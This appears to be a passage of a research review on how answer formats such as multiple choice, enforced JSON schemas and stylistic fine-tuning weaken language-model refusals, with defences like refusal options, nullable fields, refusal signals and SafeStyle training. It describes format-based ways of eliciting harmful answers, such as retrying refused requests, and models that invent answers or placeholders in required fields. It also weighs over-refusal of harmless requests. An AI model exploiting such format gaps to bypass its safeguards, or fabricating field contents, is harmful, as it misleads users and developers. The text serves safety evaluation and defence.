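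When the models answered freely first and converted the answer afterwards, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. This fits Epifantsev and colleagues' finding that instructing a model to reply with a letter weakens refusal even when the format isn't enforced, although the two effects may have different causes.

Three of the newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. But when software enforced XML on mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59.4 points because it put a placeholder in the answer field, such as a statement that it would solve the problem. An older model, GPT-5 nano, handled the same prompt well. A model can therefore fill a field with worthless text even when it can find the answer and has no reason to refuse.

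Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give reason for caution about small format effects. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, they argue that some earlier studies used prompts that weren't comparable across formats. They converted one template into each format, tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks, and found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

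The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each tested at two significance thresholds. At the usual threshold, format had a significant effect in two of the 24, raising accuracy in one and lowering it in the other. Chance alone would produce about one such result. The nonsignificant results don't rule out an effect, however. On one task, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, but the difference was not significant.

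Accuracy measures may also miss a loss of detail. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered ordinary questions under trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas. Their answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive. In the three models the researchers examined most closely, restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims.

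For one model, the judge found a 23% drop in quality when it compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, but only a 3.5% drop when it scored each answer alone. A study that scores harmful answers one at a time could similarly fail to detect that a format had made them much less detailed.

All of these tasks were harmless, but judging by the numbers, an ordinary loss of accuracy probably wouldn't offset a large fall in refusals. Suppose a format cuts refusals from 90% to 50% and the accuracy of the answers from 60% to 56%. The share of requests that get a correct answer still rises from 6% to 28%.

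### Safety scores in two formats

The gaps Gringras found between multiple-choice and open answers varied from test to test. Five models answered 220 questions, once with options and once without. The scores below are the share of safe or correct answers. They combine results from ordinary requests and from a set-up in which a model answers three times and then merges the results. This set-up made little difference overall.

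| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Resisting the user's opinion | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Common misconceptions | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models looked safer in open answers on the first three tests but less knowledgeable on the last. The format also changed which model resisted the user's opinion most often. It was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice (57.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 in open answers (75.0%).

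Gringras warns that these gaps also reflect the change in scoring method. On the bias test, for instance, any wrong letter counted as unsafe, even if the model had only misread the passage. This matters because much of the gap came from the 28 questions whose passage gave a clear answer, where scores were 91.1% with options and 99.3% without.

In an audit of 30 open answers to the bias questions, the judge had scored none too leniently. But with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, twice the gap the audit was meant to check.

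In a small follow-up, Gringras removed the options but told GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to commit to an answer. The judge rated 12 of 20 responses safe, compared with all 20 when the models could answer freely. Gringras had picked these cases because of their earlier results, so they probably exaggerate the difference. The results still suggest that pressure to choose can affect safety ratings even without printed options.

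An older study found a much wider gap between formats. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) put 1,442 harmful requests to 13 models. When the models answered in open form, at most 2.7% of responses were harmful. They then showed each model a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request and asked which was better. The rate at which models failed to choose the refusal ranged from 4.3% to 66.1%.

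In this task, the harmful text was already in the prompt and the model only had to compare it with a refusal, so a failure is very different from a harmful open answer. The scoring also counted a model as failing if it declined to choose. Llama-2-13B failed 31.62% of the time, but 13.87 points of that, almost half of its apparent safety failures, were refusals to choose. Such refusals were only a small part of the failures in the four other models that Mou and colleagues examined this way. The finding that models are worse at judging harmful text than at avoiding writing it therefore still holds, but it doesn't measure how much they disclose.

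### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The same distinction matters for tests that developers use to judge whether a model is dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Epifantsev and colleagues later used. It argues for testing knowledge because other obstacles to building a weapon, such as getting equipment, may weaken over time, and because some knowledge helps people overcome them. A high score is therefore a reason for concern about what a model knows, but it doesn't show that the model would disclose that knowledge.

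Some scoring methods cannot record a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases Beam's chemistry score on the probability the model assigns to each answer option. The model doesn't write a reply, so even one that would refuse every question in conversation can get a perfect score. The report describes the test as a forced-choice measure of knowledge that doesn't directly establish a difference in the ability to misuse chemistry.

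Models rarely refuse these questions, even when the test has them write a response. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for gpt-oss-120b of 0.6% on the biology questions (about eight questions) and 1.7% on the chemistry questions (about seven). Three other models refused none. These figures cover only multiple choice, so they don't show how often the models would refuse the same questions if asked to answer in prose. A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, could reveal a format effect by giving refusal rates for the same questions in several formats.

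A multiple-choice score can also overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) dropped the biology questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. This removed about a third of the test, leaving 868 of 1,273 questions. If the three models had guessed at random and independently, they would all have been right on only about 20 questions. Many answers could evidently be inferred from the options, and a model that can pick them out this way might be unable to supply the same facts in prose. Gringras found a gap in this direction for general knowledge but did not test hazardous knowledge.

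### Crossing format with content

A better experiment could borrow the method of training a model to refuse harmless questions. Researchers would ask the original model and the refusing version the same questions, with known answers, requesting responses both in prose and in a form with required fields. They could then measure how much the form reduces accuracy in the original model and how it affects refusal in the other.

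Comparing the two would also help to settle whether a model that knows the answer fills a required field with the truth or a plausible falsehood. Suppose each field has four permitted values, the original model fills in 70% of them correctly, and the refusing version answers 60% of the questions in the form. If the refusing version gives its real answers, about 42% of all its responses should be correct (0.6 × 0.7), assuming the questions it answers are about as hard as the rest. If it only guesses, about 15% should be correct (0.6 × 0.25).

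A refusal taught for an experiment may be easier to suppress than one from ordinary safety training. Nikolić and colleagues partly addressed this problem by rewriting mathematics problems to involve dangerous subjects while keeping the calculations the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them without special training. To check that the rewriting hadn't made the problems harder, the researchers also wrote matching versions about subjects such as unicorns.

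An experiment could vary format and content independently. Each problem would have a dangerous-sounding version and a harmless one, both written with and without candidate answers, and all four versions would appear in every output format. Candidate answers can appear in a paragraph as well as in a list of options. If a format lowered refusals only when candidate answers were present, the supplied content would be part of the cause. If a format lowered accuracy as much on harmless problems as on dangerous-sounding ones, refusal would not explain the loss.

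One scoring rule should cover every format. Before scoring, a program would replace each multiple-choice letter with the text of its option and remove any markup. The judge would then record separately whether the response was a refusal, what it added to the request and whether the addition was correct. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check in their writing test by having the judge score LaTeX answers with and without the markup. The drop in quality remained when the markup was removed, so the symbols' effect on the judge couldn't fully explain it.

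A judge's accuracy can differ between formats. Suppose 20% of answers are truly harmful in both prose and a form, and the judge catches 90% of them in each. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers in prose and 15% in the form, the measured rates are 22% and 30%. The study would report an eight-point format effect even though the true rates are equal. Researchers can detect this by having people score a random sample from each format and reporting the judge's errors for each.

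## Ways to keep refusal available in a fixed format

Developers can keep refusal available by changing the request, the software that returns the answer, or the model's training. Changing the request is easiest because it takes only a line or two of text.

### A refusal option and a safety instruction

Chen and colleagues tested a refusal option on six models, using their English questions and the instruction to pick an option and explain it.

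| | Harmful answers without the refusal option | With it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% | 8% |

Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option for only 2.0% of the questions, refused in its own words for 33.3%, and gave harmful answers to the rest. When the questions had no options or instructions, it gave harmful answers to only 5.3% of them, so a general failure to refuse can't explain these results.

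A refusal option helps only a model disposed to use it. Survey respondents know what "prefer not to answer" is for, but a model trained mostly on written refusals may not connect them with a fifth option in a multiple-choice question. If it looks for the option that best answers the question, it will rank the refusal option last. The open-weight models in PhantomFill likewise kept inventing answers even when the schema offered escape values.

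Chen and colleagues also tested a safety instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt, with the question unchanged. It lowered the rate of harmful answers just as much, to 1.3%. But they tested the instruction on only one model, and that model could ignore the format, which an enforced schema would prevent.

A developer can add a refusal option to a form, but a user who wants harmful information will write a question without one. A safety instruction in the system prompt still applies when the user chooses the format, because the developer controls that prompt.

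### Room to decline inside a schema

In a schema, a value that means "no answer" serves as a refusal option, but developers often have to add it themselves. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, an enforced schema must list every field as required. A developer can make a field effectively optional by allowing null. Otherwise, the model must fill every field with a non-null value, and GPT-5.5 invented answers under that condition in PhantomFill.

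Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for Claude, allows up to 24 optional fields per request and up to 16 fields that accept more than one type of value, such as text or null. Each optional field makes the schema harder to enforce, so Anthropic advises developers who reach the limits to make fields required where possible. This is sensible engineering, but it encourages forms that give the model no way to decline.

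The order of the fields may also matter, because a model writes a record from beginning to end. If the field for declining comes last, the model reaches it only after writing the answer. OpenAI's software keeps the order in the schema, while Anthropic's puts all required fields before the optional ones. A developer who wants the model to decide first whether to answer should therefore make the field for declining required and put it at the top. Measuring how much this helps would take an experiment.

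OpenAI also recommends telling the model what to return when the input doesn't suit the task, such as empty values or a fixed sentence. Otherwise the model will try to fill the schema and may invent the contents.

### How providers signal a refusal

A provider can also let a refusal bypass the developer's schema. OpenAI's API puts the model's refusal message in a separate field named "refusal". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, presents this field as a way for programs to detect a refusal.

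With Claude, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the text may not match it. The response's stop reason, a label for why the model stopped writing, is "refusal" in these cases. The request still counts as successful, and Anthropic charges for the generated text.

When a developer enforces a schema on Claude, Anthropic's software automatically adds a system prompt that explains the format. Outside researchers therefore can't test enforcement on Claude without a format instruction, and format instructions alone can weaken refusal in some models. The schema doesn't restrict Claude's separate reasoning stage, so the model can reason about whether to decline before it begins the record.

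Safety classifiers use the same stop reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the content is empty if a classifier stops a reply before it starts, and that developers should discard the partial text if it stops one partway through. The response usually includes the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology.

Anthropic's pages conflict on refusals that the model writes itself. *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as ordinary text, whereas the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* gives them the same stop reason as classifier blocks. Programs should therefore handle both.

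Google's services signal a block in different ways. On Google Cloud, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks a reply removes the reply's content and gives a reason such as "SAFETY". In the interface that *Safety settings* covers, a blocked request or reply causes an error, and the blocked content isn't returned. Either way, the program gets no record to check against a schema.

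These Google signals report decisions by filters, not the model's own refusals. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Gemini can also follow a schema, as Google's *Structured outputs* describes, so developers who use that feature should test how the model's refusals reach their program.

### What a developer's program must handle

Before reading the record, a program should check why the model stopped. OpenAI lists three cases to rule out: the reply reached its length limit, the model refused, or a content filter interrupted the reply.

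Programs that skip this check can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a charity uses a model to sort incoming messages by urgency, and the model refuses one about self-harm. If the program treats an unreadable answer as "not urgent", it will mislabel the message, which is possibly dangerous. Error counts may not reveal the problem, because Anthropic reports refusals as successful responses, even when a developer submits requests in bulk.

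Automatic retries create a different risk. Many programs resend a request when the returned record is invalid. This helps when the record is missing a bracket, but a program that also treats refusals as invalid will resend a harmful request after the model refuses it. If a model refused 90% of the time and each attempt were independent, five attempts would produce at least one answer 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, since models refuse many requests every time, but some of the refused prompts that Jordan repeated did eventually get answers.

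When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic also offers to pass it to another Claude model. This helps people whose harmless work triggered the classifier. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to that model's capabilities. But the effects of format differ greatly between models, so a developer who uses this feature needs to test every model that might answer.

A field in a schema can also cause a refusal, even if the subject is harmless. One of Anthropic's classifiers screens for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and a JSON field named "reasoning" or "thinking" is a common trigger. Anthropic advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

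Another approach is to let the model answer in prose and convert the answer to a record afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that this often recovered accuracy lost to the format. It should also preserve a prose refusal, because the format is applied only after the model has answered or refused. This adds a second step, and the converting program must be able to handle refusals. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, so the benefit for refusal still needs a direct test.

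### Training a model to refuse in the format

These changes don't help much if the model won't use the option to refuse. Chen and colleagues therefore tried training Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had mostly ignored that option. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

The first attempt trained the model only on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals. The model then refused many harmless multiple-choice questions too. Every multiple-choice example in training ended in a refusal, so the model could answer them all correctly by recognising the format and ignoring the subject.

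The second attempt combined 210 harmful questions and their refusals with 210 harmless questions in the same format. The format no longer predicted the right response, so the model had to use the content of the question.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 60 new harmful questions | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusals of 60 new harmless questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the harmless questions | 86.7% | 93.3% |

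The drop from 39 harmful answers to none is too large to be chance. But with no failures in 60 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The same applies to refusals of harmless questions. The gain in accuracy is only four more correct answers, so it may mean little.

The pilot also doesn't show how far the training generalizes. It covered one small model, in Chinese, and the test questions used the same format as the training questions. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for English, for required fields or for the questions written by models, which even GPT-5 had failed. A harder test would include harmless questions that sound dangerous, since a model could learn to separate obvious crimes from ordinary exam questions and still misjudge cases in between.

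### SafeStyle

SafeStyle applies a similar idea to a model that someone is fine-tuning for another purpose. Xiao and colleagues designed it to counter the loss of safety they had found after training on harmless examples in one style. It adds 50 safety examples, rewritten to match the style of the other training data. If that data consists of 10,000 harmless poems, for instance, the safety examples also ask for poems.

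The table gives the change in attack success rate after fine-tuning, in percentage points. Each model was tested on harmful requests in the style it had just learned. The most informative comparison is between safety examples that match that style and the same kind of examples in their original mix of styles, because it shows what matching the style adds.

| Style | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Matched | Qwen2.5-3B: original | Matched | Gemma 3 12B: original | Matched |
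|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | −3.2 | −3.6 | +4.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Poem | +16.6 | −1.5 | +8.0 | −5.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| News story | +4.5 | −8.2 | +22.6 | −6.0 | −6.7 | −14.1 |
| Legal document | +9.6 | −8.6 | +44.5 | −6.4 | +5.8 | −4.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.9 | −34.0 | −13.7 | −50.5 | +11.2 | −10.5 |
| Code function | −1.7 | −8.4 | +3.7 | −0.9 | +0.9 | −3.0 |

After fine-tuning with matched examples, every model was safer in every style than before. Matching helped a little with lists, where the original examples already worked fairly well, and a lot with poems and legal documents, as expected if the models had seen few refusals in those styles.

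Xiao and colleagues also compared SafeStyle with four other defences. Freezing the layers thought to control safety did little, and Qwen's attack success rate for legal documents still rose by 72 points. Adding a safety prompt only when the fine-tuned model was in use slightly outperformed SafeStyle for Gemma and code, but let Llama's rate for legal documents rise by 31 points. Rewording the safety examples to resemble the training data, without specifically matching its style, worked about as well as leaving them unchanged.

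The fourth defence limited how much fine-tuning could alter the first few tokens of a reply. It usually kept the attack success rate almost level, which fits the theory that refusal depends heavily on those tokens. But Gemma's rate rose by 26.7 points with Shakespearean English, and the models often learned the new style less well. For harmless legal documents, the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred Qwen's answers to GPT-4o's rose by 11.5 points with this defence and by 29.7 with SafeStyle.

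SafeStyle usually preserved most of the improvement from fine-tuning, but there were exceptions. Qwen's score for harmless requests in Shakespearean English rose by 6.5 points with SafeStyle, compared with 12.2 with no defence. More safety examples made the model safer but reduced this score further, so the researchers settled on 50.

Matching the style of safety examples to the training data matters less when the training data already have varied styles. The researchers tested this on Dolly and on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. They picked ten common two-word sequences from the style patterns in each set and had GPT-4o work them into the safety examples. On Dolly, SafeStyle beat the original safety examples by less than one point in all three models, so nearly all the protection came from including safety examples at all. On Alpaca, the advantage ranged from about 1 to 6 points.

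SafeStyle also avoids the problem in Chen and colleagues' first attempt, because the fine-tuning data include thousands of harmless examples in the same style as the refusals. Its main limit is that it repairs damage from fine-tuning, and the researchers tested it on models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much matched refusals would improve a leading model that already has extensive safety training.

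### Safe completions and partial answers

A form often mixes harmless fields with one whose answer would disclose something dangerous. The best response may be to fill in most of the form and leave that field empty. Training that treats every response as either full compliance or outright refusal does little to encourage this.

The safe-completion training that OpenAI used for GPT-5 rewards partial answers because it scores the response itself and multiplies helpfulness by safety. Suppose a complete record scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety because one field contains dangerous instructions. Its reward is 0. A refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2, while a record with only the dangerous field left empty might score 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. But the model can give this partial record only if the enforced schema allows the field to be empty.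 If the schema requires a value, the model can write something general in a free-text field, but it can't do this when the field accepts only a fixed list of dangerous values.

The same rule could make a model more willing to answer harmful multiple-choice questions. A single letter reveals very little, so a grader that looks at the output might rate it as fairly safe. If a letter scored 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, its reward would be 0.45, more than double that of the refusal in the previous example. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much the answer would help someone do harm, and the grader could judge that only by reading the letter together with the question.

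Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 resisted nearly all the questions people wrote. But when it had to choose and explain, it gave harmful answers to most of the questions it had written itself. Some of those answers may have been mild enough for a safe completion, but the experiment can't show how much the training contributed to either result.

Partial answers are also a problem for software, because a partly filled record that fits the schema would presumably arrive as a normal answer, with no refusal signal. The developer's program then can't distinguish a field that is empty because the information doesn't exist from one the model withheld. A separate field for the reason would show which it is.

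### Harmless refusals and untested formats

Even a small increase in refusals of harmless requests can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day and answers 6 of the 10 that are harmful. A fix that stops all six but also refuses 1% of the harmless requests would turn away about 100 of them a day. That may be worthwhile for blocking dangerous biology but not for blocking mildly dishonest business advice. Chen and colleagues' test of 60 harmless questions is too small to rule out a true refusal rate of 6%, which would mean almost 600 refusals a day.

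Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can also trigger its classifiers. A refusal option may interfere less with such work, but Chen and colleagues reported its effect only on harmful questions. Models sometimes choose "Unknown" when they have the answer, so they might also choose a refusal option for harmless questions.

It is also unclear whether a fix for one format protects another. Wang and colleagues found that training on safe answers in prose barely improved multiple-choice answers. Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle kept models safe in styles absent from its training, but those styles may have been closer to the training styles than prose is to multiple choice. Researchers could test whether refusal carries over to new formats by training a model to refuse in prose, lists and multiple choice, then giving it forms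 with required fields.

Until such tests exist, developers should check each new format separately. They should send harmful and harmless versions of the same kind of request through the complete system, with the schema enforced, and record whether the model declined, whether the program recognised the refusal and what the user received.
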